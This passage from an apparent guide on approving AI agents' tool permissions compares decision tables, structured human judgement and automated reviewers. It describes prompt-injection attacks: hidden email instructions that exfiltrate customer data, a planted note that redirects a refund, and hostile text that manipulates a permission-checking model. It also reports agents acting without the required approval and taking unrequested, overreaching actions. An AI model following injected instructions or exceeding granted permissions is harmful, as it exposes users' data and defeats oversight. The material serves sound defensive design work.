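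A well-developed example of this approach in software security is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which helps organisations decide how urgently to deal with a flaw in their software. They grade the flaw on points such as whether attackers are already exploiting it and whether it endangers public safety, and a table converts the grades into a priority such as "scheduled" or "out-of-cycle".

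*Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, published by CERT/CC, the coordination centre that maintains SSVC, explains why both the grades and the outcomes are words. A decision is an action, and a score can be awkward to turn into one. The common scoring system for software flaws is accurate only to within about half a point, and the recommended boundary between "high" and "critical" is 9.0. CERT/CC therefore estimates that a flaw with a score of 8.9 has a 40% chance of being critical. CERT/CC argues that numbers are more useful when there are data and people agree on how to measure, and the management of software flaws does not yet meet either condition. Most agent tools also lack both the data and an agreed way to measure.

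A table also makes disagreements easier to find. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* recommends working from a plain list of rows, because a colleague can then say "I'm unsure about row 16". Two teams can use the same criteria and still give a row different outcomes if one accepts more risk than the other.

The retailer does not have to discuss all 81 rows. It can fill them in with three rules, which it applies in order:

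| Rule | Outcome | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| The data grade is 1 | Refuse | 27 |
| Every grade is at least 2 | Allow | 16 |
| Anything else | Ask a person | 38 |

CERT/CC suggests that if every outcome covers more than 15 rows, an organisation should ask whether its analysts use all the information they collect. An early version of SSVC had 225 rows for four outcomes, so analysts spent time on distinctions that did not affect the decision.

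The retailer has the same problem, because its rules never distinguish a 2 from a 3. A reviewer who spends an afternoon finding out whether staff can undo an action in a minute or in a day will get the same verdict either way. If the retailer kept these rules, it could record only whether each grade was a 1, which would reduce the 81 rows to 16 without changing any verdict. Or it could change the rules to use the extra information, for example by asking a person about any tool with more than two 2s.

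CERT/CC also describes a way to test how much each criterion matters. An analyst shuffles the grades for one criterion among the rows and counts how often the outcomes change. If they never change, the table doesn't need that criterion. For the retailer's table, shuffling the data grades would change about 44% of outcomes on average, compared with about 13% for each of the other three criteria. The retailer may want data to count for this much, but it should know that its rules give data this much influence.

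Such a test cannot show that the outcomes are right. CERT/CC explains that people decide the outcomes in an SSVC table, rather than fitting them to data about past cases. A table can be consistent and still approve tools that cause harm, so the retailer should try its rules on some past requests whose consequences it already knows.

The rules allow the order lookup and the refunds, since neither has a grade of 1. They prohibit the database queries because of their grade of 1 for data. They refer the email tool to a person because it has a 1 for both reversibility and reach.

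The verdict on refunds is tentative because the daily total is still unknown. If the retailer treated reversibility as "not known", and therefore as a 1, the rules would send refunds to a person too. An unknown data grade, also treated as a 1, would lead straight to a refusal. The retailer could add a rule requiring the reviewer to find the missing information first.

### Rules about combinations

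The table considers each tool separately, so it misses Willison's "lethal trifecta". Once the support agent can look up orders, email to any address would complete that combination. The retailer can add a rule, ahead of the table, that refuses any tool that completes it:

| Request | Grades only | With the combination rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of one order | Allow | Allow |
| Refunds up to 100 euros | Allow | Allow |
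| Email to any address | Ask a person | Refuse |
| Read-only queries on the whole database | Refuse | Refuse |

The refusal is a problem because the agent can't answer customers without email. But the rule applies to this version of the tool, which can send to any address, and the retailer could consider a version that can send to fewer addresses. Asking a person to approve the request would be less disruptive than refusing it, but Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt, so this may not add much protection.

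The outcome also depends on the sequence of requests. If the retailer had granted email first, the order lookup would have completed the combination, and the rule would have blocked the lookup instead. It is better to apply a combination rule to all the tools an agent would hold and then decide which one to give up.

Meta published a similar rule in 2025, called the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision. This rule is stricter than the retailer's because it counts changing something as well as sending data out. Under Meta's rule, an agent with both the order lookup and the refund tool would need supervision.

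Both rules can fail if an organisation applies them to one agent at a time. Suppose the retailer divides the work between two agents. The first reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and writes notes, and the second reads the notes and sends replies. The first cannot contact anyone outside, and the second has no direct access to customers' emails or the order system. Each agent passes the rule, but the notes can carry both an attacker's instructions and the private data from the first agent to the second.

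Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such arrangements before anyone switches the agents on. The method maps which agents could influence which others. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. To keep the map manageable, Parisel includes only links between agents whose permissions are far enough apart in the organisation, with extra weight for sensitive resources. The organisation sets the minimum distance. The method then treats each agent as if it also held the permissions of every agent it could influence, directly or through others.

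Some of the patterns it looks for involve approval. In one of Parisel's examples, one agent requests access and another decides whether to grant it after reading evidence in a shared queue. The requesting agent can write to that queue, so it can influence the decision about its own request. Someone who checked either agent's permissions alone would see nothing wrong.

Parisel's model is deliberately cautious. A link on the map means that influence is possible, but does not prove that data or instructions would travel along it. The worked example is invented, so it does not show how many false alarms a real company would get. The method seems best suited to flagging arrangements for a person to review. An organisation that refused every flagged arrangement could wrongly refuse many.

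### Rules that become too broad

Fixed rules are predictable only if they are narrow, and many people write broad ones. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands (text instructions to the computer) without asking. It also reported that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as one that allowed any command beginning with "python". Such a rule is broader than it looks, because an agent that can run any Python program can do almost anything it could do with unrestricted commands.

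Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had a very broad one, and in the second, about half did. The share of users with allow rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic published these figures to promote its automatic reviewer, so it had a reason to present hand-written rules unfavourably, but the figures are counts of users' actual settings. Rules probably accumulate because people write one after a prompt interrupts them, to prevent the next interruption, and nothing later reminds them to remove it.

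The automatic reviewer ignores the broadest of these rules while running, because they would let commands skip its checks. Those rules take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

Better software could make narrow rules less work. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions for agents. Twelve tried to reduce the user's effort, eleven expressed the rules in a formal language, and twelve enforced them deterministically, so that the same call always gets the same answer. They conclude that none fully achieves all three aims, which may be slightly too harsh, because one system, FORGE, appears in their discussion of each aim. Still, precise rules take effort to write, and if a language model writes them from an ordinary sentence, somebody has to check that the rules match what the sentence meant.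 Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Without that ability, a rule that had become too broad would be hard to correct.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These were better at letting users change their rules, but the rules did not always work as labelled. With a tool set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and the browser's record of the call showed that approval was not required. The user could prevent this only by removing access to the tool. ChatGPT asked for approval before using Gmail in an ordinary chat, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking. These are observations of a few products that change quickly, and an email draft does little harm, but a retailer that relies on an ask rule should test whether the agent asks.

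### Why a good score should not lift a hard limit

An organisation that uses rules may also calculate a risk score for each request, but a very good score should not override a refusal. For example, the database queries' top grades for reversibility and reach could produce a good total score, but would not make a leak of every customer's records any less serious. The retailer made the data rule a hard limit so that other advantages could not compensate for that harm.

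A limit is also easier to get around if a high enough total score can lift it. The manager who wants a tool usually describes the need for it, and the supplier describes its risks, so either of them can get a dangerous tool approved by improving its other grades without making it any safer. Scores are also least reliable for the rare, severe harms that most hard limits exist to prevent, because there are few past cases to base them on.

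A score is safer if it can add restrictions but never remove them. A person could then review an unusually risky refund even though the rules allow refunds, while the database queries would stay blocked however well they scored. Anthropic's reviewer works similarly, letting organisations add their own "hard deny" rules that apply even when a user asks for the action.

Progent lets an organisation rank its rules, so that a department's rules cannot override the company's. If a company-wide rule explicitly allows a tool call, Progent follows it without checking the lower-ranking rules, so a department cannot forbid that call. A company that uses such a system should therefore mostly use company-wide rules for prohibitions and leave permissions to the levels below.

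The main objection to hard limits is that they sometimes block a request that deserves approval. When this happens, the person responsible for the rule should change it openly and record the reason, so that the next similar request gets the same treatment. Such refusals are also a reason to have few hard limits. The retailer's data rule alone rules out 27 of the 81 combinations, including a tool that the agent can't work without and that has the best possible grades for reversibility and reach.

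## Deciding by structured judgement

Instead of refusing every tool with a data grade of 1, a reviewer could ask why the grade is 1 and whether another version of the tool would avoid the problem. But people who decide case by case also get tired, take a liking to a supplier, or reach different verdicts on the same facts. Structured judgement leaves the verdict to a person but fixes the order of the work:

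1. Before any request arrives, the organisation chooses its criteria and writes an anchor for each grade, which describes what a tool must be like to receive it.
2. The reviewer notes the evidence on a criterion before grading it.
3. The reviewer grades each criterion by itself, ignoring the other grades.
4. The reviewer forms an overall verdict only after finishing all the grades.
5. If the verdict departs from what the grades imply, the reviewer explains why in writing.

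The last step makes sense only if the grades imply a verdict. The retailer can use its decision table as the default and leave the verdict open where the entry is "ask a person". A reviewer who departs from the table is overriding it.

### Delaying the verdict

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony describe a version of this procedure for business decisions, called the mediating assessments protocol. They begin with job interviews, in which an interviewer forms an impression of a candidate within minutes, asks questions that confirm it, and is slow to change it. Irrelevant facts, such as the candidate's height, can also influence the impression. Similarly, a reviewer who watches an impressive demonstration of an agent's tool could then grade the tool's handling of data too kindly.

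In 1956 Kahneman, then in the Israeli Army, replaced interviewers' overall ratings of recruits with separate scores for six traits, such as punctuality and sociability. The average of the six predicted recruits' performance better than the old ratings had. An intuitive overall rating was also useful if interviewers gave it after scoring the traits, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions. Kahneman later said an essential purpose of the protocol was "to delay intuition", NZ Herald reported.

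When a company uses the protocol to consider an acquisition, the team investigating the deal ends each chapter of its report with a rating of how strongly the evidence in that chapter counts for or against the deal, leaving aside how much the topic matters. Board members consider each rating, first alone and then together. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until all the ratings are on display, unless there is a deal-breaker, such as evidence of accounting fraud, which ends the discussion at once.

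Kahneman and his co-authors recommend starting with any question that could settle the decision by itself, since the cost of a new technology hardly matters if it doesn't work. The retailer could therefore grade data first. Kahneman and his co-authors also advise against giving the ratings explicit weights, because executives reject methods that leave no room for intuition, including intuition about how the criteria interact. That reason is partly about what executives will accept, and a method they reject could still be accurate.

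They also describe a venture capital firm that stopped rating founders as "an A, a B, or a C" and now compares each one with named founders its staff already know. A retailer can do something similar by naming a familiar tool as an example of each grade.

There is little evidence for the protocol itself. Members of the firm said it saved time and led them to better decisions on several investments, but Kahneman and his co-authors say it will take years to measure the effects. Their case relies mainly on research into hiring, where dozens of studies have found that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions than unstructured ones.

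### Explaining how the harm would happen

Psychologists who assess whether someone is likely to become violent use a similar procedure called structured professional judgement, with guides such as HCR-20. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* explains how such guides work. The evaluator rates whether each risk factor on a list drawn from research on violence is present and whether it is relevant to this person. The evaluator also writes a formulation, an account of why this person might become violent and in what circumstances, and recommends ways to manage the risk. The evaluator decides the overall rating, such as low, moderate or high, rather than deriving it from a total score.

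The distinction between presence and relevance would be useful in assessing tools. If a supplier had a security breach last year, the record should include it. But the breach may have little bearing on the request if it affected the supplier's cloud service and the retailer runs the tool on its own servers.

A formulation could be even more useful, because a reviewer who can describe how a tool would cause harm can also see which step to prevent. The support manager can learn from a grade of 1 for data that the request is dangerous, but not what to change.

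### Formulas and human verdicts

The main alternative to a reviewer's verdict is a formula. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish two ways of combining information. People using the clinical method think the facts over informally and may discuss them with others, while the mechanical method uses an explicit procedure, such as an equation, to produce the answer.

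In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined the results of studies that compared the two methods. According to Palo Alto University, they covered 136 studies, and mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate overall and far more accurate in roughly a third of the comparisons. The advantage held across tasks, types of judge and levels of experience. Clinical predictions did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which is a reason to be careful about calls with a supplier's sales team.

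Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues that people are good at choosing and grading the relevant facts but bad at combining them. In one study Dawes cites, expert doctors graded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that combined the doctors' grades for the separate features did.

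The formula does not have to be sophisticated. Dawes compared human judges with two kinds of formula in five sets of predictions. One put the facts on a common scale and gave them equal weight. The other took its weights from past cases, and researchers then tested it on new ones. The figures are correlations with the true answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

| Prediction | Judges | Equal weights | Weights from past cases |
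|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient had neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Formulas with equal weights predicted better than the judges in every comparison, though the judges' figure for professors' ratings covers only 23 students. None of the formulas predicted outcomes especially well, but the judges' predictions were worse.

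These results support the early steps of structured judgement and cast doubt on the later ones. The doctors in the Hodgkin's study graded each feature before giving an overall verdict, but the verdict still had no predictive value. If that were typical, the retailer should keep its reviewer's grades and use a formula to make the decision from them.

Human judgement does better against formulas in research on violence, where the formulas are actuarial tools. These assign points to fixed risk factors and use the total to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. According to Palo Alto University, a 2008 survey by Guy of 113 studies found that structured professional judgement predicted violence about as well as actuarial tools, particularly when researchers used the evaluator's overall rating instead of adding up the items. In 2011, Singh, Grann and Fazel combined 68 studies with 25,980 participants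 and nine assessment tools, and also found that the two types performed about equally.

In a dissertation on these guides, Chevalier (2017) notes that studies often leave out the evaluator's overall rating, and rarely compare it with the total score when they do include it. There may therefore be much less evidence about whether the final judgement adds anything than the number of studies suggests.

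The two bodies of research may conflict less than they seem to. Evaluators who use HCR-20 must work through a fixed list before they decide, whereas clinical judgement as Grove and Meehl define it can be informal. Structure probably narrows the gap in accuracy between people and formulas, though the Hodgkin's study suggests that it doesn't always do so.

Even good methods make many mistakes. A 2012 analysis by Fazel and colleagues covered 24,827 people. Only 41% of those classed as high risk by tools for predicting violent offending went on to commit a violent offence, while 91% of those classed as low risk did not. A retailer whose reviewers were equally accurate would refuse many tools that would have caused no trouble.

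### When to override the grades

An override helps when the reviewer knows something decisive that the criteria don't cover. Suppose the table allows the refund tool, but the payment company then announces that attackers have stolen its customers' access keys. The reviewer should stop the approval. Such facts are rare, a colleague can check them, and they would change almost anyone's verdict. Accounting fraud is the same kind of fact in the acquisition example.

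An override adds noise when the reviewer only reconsiders facts that the grades already reflect, because the same reviewer may decide the same case differently on different days. Dawes describes experiments in which researchers built formulas to imitate individual judges, using only the judges' own past decisions. The formulas usually predicted outcomes better than the judges did, including for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists in one study. Formulas with random weights did about as well, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. The judges' particular policies therefore seem to have contributed little beyond those directions, although the usual explanation had been that a formula applied a judge's policy without the judge's lapses.

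In one apparent exception, loan officers who predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 72% for the formulas built to imitate them. Another researcher then rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very uneven distributions, and found that 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the loan officers they were built to imitate.

People can easily mistake an ordinary case for an exceptional one. Dawes recalls a hospital that stopped using a formula for diagnosing patients because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who did better. People notice a formula's silly mistakes and may not keep count of their own.

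A reviewer who overrides the default should explain in writing what the decisive fact is, where it came from and why no criterion covers it. If the reviewer can write only that the benefits seem to outweigh the risks, the default should stand. The retailer should require a stronger case for loosening a restriction than for tightening one, for the same reason that a good score should not lift a hard limit. If reviewers keep giving the same explanation, the retailer should change the criteria.

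### A new tool has no track record

In all these fields, researchers could eventually check the predictions against outcomes: which prisoners reoffended, which firms went bankrupt and how the students did. A new tool has no such outcome data, and its supplier may change it before enough accumulates. Research supports HCR-20's risk factors, whereas the retailer chose its four criteria by reasoning. Nobody yet knows whether reviewers of agents' tools make better decisions than a decision table when they override it.

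The reviewer's own experience can mislead too. The retailer doesn't use the tools it refuses, so the reviewer never learns which of them would have been safe. Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Dawes describes a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, pays it less attention and receives a smaller tip. A reviewer who distrusts a supplier may watch its tools more closely and so find more faults in them.

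Dawes does not think a lack of outcome data justifies returning to intuition. A university cannot measure applicants' lifelong professional success before admitting them, but it has good reason to think intelligence and past achievement help, so it can still combine measures of both.

A 1974 dispute in Denver shows how structured judgement can work. The city's police wanted to replace their standard bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Each side argued for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on each aim. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each aim should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the standard one and less likely to cause serious injury, and the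 city adopted it.

Approving a tool also mixes questions of policy with questions of fact. The retailer's managers can decide how much a customer's privacy matters, while its engineers find out what a database query returns. But the Denver case shows only that separating the questions can lead to an agreement, not that the new bullet reduced injuries.

The retailer can measure consistency immediately by giving the same request to two reviewers and comparing their grades. According to the MIT Sloan Management Review article, when companies run such tests, supposedly interchangeable professionals often differ by 50% or more. If the reviewers give different grades, at least one of them is wrong, though both may be wrong even when they agree.

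### Testing separate questions with an AI reviewer

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, come close to testing this approach on agents. Their system decides on individual calls, not grants. A language model answers five questions about each call, choosing from fixed answers:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action or only a conversation? | Action, conversation |
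| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| Does the action risk irreversible harm or the disclosure of private data? | High, low |
| Does the tool serve the user's goal? | Directly, as a necessary step, as a helpful extra, not at all |
| Do the inputs fit the user's request? | Yes, no |

The first of nine fixed rules to match the answers then determines the verdict. Suppose Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. While reading her transactions, the agent finds a note from an attacker, Eve, with instructions to send the money to Eve instead. If the agent tries to pay Eve, the model should answer that a money transfer directly serves Alice's goal but that the recipient doesn't fit her request. One rule denies any call whose inputs don't fit the request. The agent can still pay Bob, because that call passes the same test.

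Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, an extension with longer and more open-ended tasks. Together these gave 7,545 attack cases for each of two models. With Qwen3-235B, the share of successful attacks fell from 26.49% to zero, and the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 62.37% to 50.13%. With MiniMax-M2.7, successful attacks fell from 2.85% to 0.08%, and completed legitimate tasks fell from 62.77% to 53.92%.

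The more relevant comparison used a smaller sample. Ma and colleagues replaced the five questions and the rules with a direct request to the same model to answer "PERMIT" or "DENY":

| Model | Successful attacks, five questions | Successful attacks, direct answer | Tasks completed, five questions | Tasks completed, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.20% | 0.61% | 45.66% | 41.96% |
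| Qwen3-235B | 0.00% | 0.25% | 29.25% | 12.75% |

Both methods stopped nearly every attack, so they differ most clearly in usefulness. With Qwen3-235B, agents completed more than twice as many tasks under the five questions as under the other method, presumably because the model refused fewer legitimate calls.

MetaPermit was also somewhat more consistent. Ma and colleagues ran 50 decisions 20 times each with MiniMax-M2.7. MetaPermit reached the same verdict all 20 times in 21 of the 50 decisions, compared with 16 for the direct answers. Their claim that it is 31% more consistent is based on this difference. The full set of five answers stayed the same in only three decisions, but much of that variation didn't affect the verdict because the rules often produce the same verdict from different answers.

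Ma and colleagues say that the two versions differ only in the form of the model's output, but the instructions they print differ in other ways. The version with five questions warns the model that tool results may contain prompt injections and tells it to ignore instructions to send money or change passwords. The direct version does neither, so the extra instructions may explain part of the improvement.

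Ma and colleagues also derived the five questions from the tasks in AgentDojo, and MetaPermit did much worse on AgentDyn. Agents using Qwen3-235B completed 45.11% of AgentDyn's shopping tasks without protection and only 9.33% with MetaPermit. Some AgentDyn tasks require an agent to use helpful instructions from third parties, which may look like departures from the user's request.

The researchers were also testing their own system. In violence risk assessment, studies by a tool's designers reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did, according to Palo Alto University.

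The rules still cannot check whether the model's answers are correct. To test whether an attacker could manipulate those answers, Ma and colleagues gave the model 95 malicious calls along with hostile text that revealed the rules and told it which answers to give. The text changed the risk answer from high to low in 16.8% of cases. MetaPermit still blocked all 95 calls, because the model still answered that the tool or its inputs did not fit the user's request.

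For the retailer, these results mostly support grading criteria separately. They provide little evidence about delaying a reviewer's verdict, because MetaPermit uses rules to make the final decision.

A test with 70 attack cases offers some support for explaining refusals. When MetaPermit gave agents a specific reason for blocking a call, they went on to complete the user's task in 50% of the cases with a refusal, compared with about 35% when it blocked calls silently.

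### Judging the database request

For the read-only queries on the whole customer database, the reviewer starts with data, the make-or-break criterion, and needs fuller anchors than the retailer's short definitions:

| Grade | Anchor | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No call can return personal data | Opening hours of the shops |
| 2 | A call can return one customer's ordinary details, such as an address and past orders, if the agent already has something that identifies the customer or the order | Lookup of one order |
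| 1 | A call can return many customers' details, or any sensitive data such as passwords or health information | Export of the mailing list |

The score on these anchors depends on what the tool can return, not on what the agent will probably ask for. Otherwise the support manager could argue for a 2, because the agent would normally search for one person at a time.

The reviewer notes the evidence before choosing a grade. The tool's specification sets no limit on the number of records, and a query without conditions returned every customer in a test copy of the database. The grade is 1. The reviewer then grades the remaining criteria in the same way and arrives at the retailer's earlier grades. Only now does the reviewer write a verdict:

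> The verdict is to refuse the request as framed. The agent needs one customer's order number, but this tool can return every customer's records. A stranger could send an email with hidden instructions to search for all customers, and if the agent can also send email, it could send the results to that stranger. The support manager should instead request a search that uses the address of the customer who wrote in and returns only that customer's order numbers. This verdict follows the decision table, so no override needs explaining.

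The fixed rules also blocked the database queries, but under them the manager had to guess what might be acceptable. The narrower search the reviewer suggested is a new request and needs its own grades, so the suggestion isn't an approval.

The same reviewer would approve the order lookup, which is also the table's result. For refunds, the table's result is "allow", but the reviewer overrides it and waits, explaining that the daily total is still unknown and that no criterion covers it. The table gives no decision on email to any address. The reviewer refuses it because nobody could take back a message that leaked a customer's details, and asks for a version that can write only to customers and couriers.

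## What human and model reviewers catch

The reviewer who judged the database request could spend an afternoon on it, but someone who approves individual calls has a few seconds, usually in the middle of other work, and may answer dozens of prompts a day. Most of the evidence on how well this kind of approval works comes from 2026 and is about agents, so it applies more directly than studies of recruits and hospital patients.

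### One dangerous command among many

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, where an agent asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

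People refused only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same.

Having a person check every command alongside the automated reviewer would have helped very little in this experiment. The automated reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so the two together would have stopped 943 instead of 937.

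There are good reasons to be careful with these figures. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it made that product the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the automated reviewer might do worse on subtler ones. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or the automated reviewer refused in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, these problems probably don't explain all of such a large gap.

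Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session's harm from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. Unrequested harm graded 7 or higher occurred in 6.3% of sessions in which people approved the calls, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer.

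These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, so they do not show how often agents cause harm overall. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, the sessions with manual approval will contain more work that can go badly wrong. The comparison is consistent with the experiment's results, but it is much weaker evidence.

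### Why people say yes

People who answer many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since few people like to admit this. One interviewee called careful reading "exhausting". Another pointed out that an agent saves little time if its user has to click something every ten seconds.

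Fatigue isn't the whole explanation. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be about quality, since a plan can be safe and still be a bad way to do the job. But a plan also arrives once, before the work starts, and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do.

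Prompts for individual calls usually say much less. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. The more informative displays, such as a preview of the changes, accompany file edits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, found that weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports it analysed. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files (some reports involved both). Unclear prompts also encourage users to let agents act without asking, since people have little reason to keep receiving prompts they can't understand.

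### What a better prompt can do

A prompt can also leave out the fact the reviewer most needs. Suppose a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv" that contains raw invoices. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer can't tell that the request breaks the user's rule unless the prompt shows what the file contains.

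Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such information helps. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers equally among four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
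| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts better seems to have helped too, but the adjusted difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero. With the better prompts, people took at least twice as long as with the short description and refused a few more safe requests.

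Even with the worst prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks were different, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The share of requests that were unsafe probably matters a lot. Half the requests in this study were unsafe, which gave the volunteers a reason to stay alert, whereas each of Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command among routine ones. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit will be the main danger where violations are rare. The retailer should expect its staff to perform more like Anthropic's testers, unless it can keep the number of prompts low.

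### Rules that hand the decision back

Users could avoid many prompts by deciding in advance. Yan tested this by having 113 people from outside the software industry supervise the same simulated day. An assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

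Thirty-four people decided on every action. Another 44 had help from a model, which allowed 8 actions and referred 10 to them, including all 7 cases of overreach. The remaining 35 began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Decided on every action | Model referred some actions | Wrote their own rules |
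|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Share of overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action, and 14.5 points less than those helped by the model. The second difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

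The rules did little because most of them left the decision until later. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant asked them during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

It is unclear why this group approved so much. Perhaps people felt that their rules already dealt with the risks, but the study can't show that. They also saw a selected set of prompts, since actions under a "never" rule didn't produce any. That selection can't fully explain the result, because about 60% of all overreach in this group went ahead, whether or not it produced a prompt, which is more than in the other two groups.

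Overreach in this study was not always harmful, either. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved and some may have welcomed. Without that call, the approval rates fall to about 32%, 40% and 61%, but their order stays the same.

No task that day required private information, so a "never" rule would have stopped every intrusion of that kind without blocking any task. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They could not have known which tasks would come up, but an organisation that has already described an agent's tasks can often tell that none will need private information, and it should then refuse access in advance.

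In the group with the model's help, the model referred every case of overreach to a person, but people then approved nearly half of them. Detecting overreach gives limited protection if it only leads to another prompt. People may not notice the problem, because participants in all three groups reported similarly high levels of control.

### Predicting what a user would say

If people mostly give the same answers, software could learn to answer for them. Wu and colleagues asked about 200 people which of their data an AI assistant could share with various tools. They used 7,563 of the answers to build a system that predicts a person's decisions from their earlier answers and those of people with similar preferences. Its predictions were correct 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system was limited to high-confidence predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of requests.

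The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because people had agreed to share in about 69% of the cases, so a program that always said yes would have been right that often. The system was right slightly less often (66.9%) for people whose earlier answers it hadn't seen. It also granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

A more serious problem is that a prediction counts as correct if it matches what the person said, even if the person made a mistake. Some requests in the study included data that the task did not need. When the agent presented such data as necessary, people shared it 78.2% of the time, but when they recognised for themselves that it was unnecessary, they refused 62.5% of the time. A perfect predictor would repeat all of these mistakes without pausing to give anyone a chance to notice them.

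Fatigue makes this worse. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since a person who approves the fortieth request may just be tired. A system trained on Claude Code's prompts could predict users' answers correctly 97% of the time by approving everything, but it would never stop a dangerous command. Prediction is useful for questions of taste, such as whether someone minds sharing the music they listen to, but not for judging whether a tool could leak a customer database.

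### Where automated reviewers go wrong

Automated reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes an earlier version of the reviewer used in the August experiment. In that version, a fast filter answers yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and a slower check then reasons about whatever the filter has flagged.

| Test | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
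|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic staff's sessions | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
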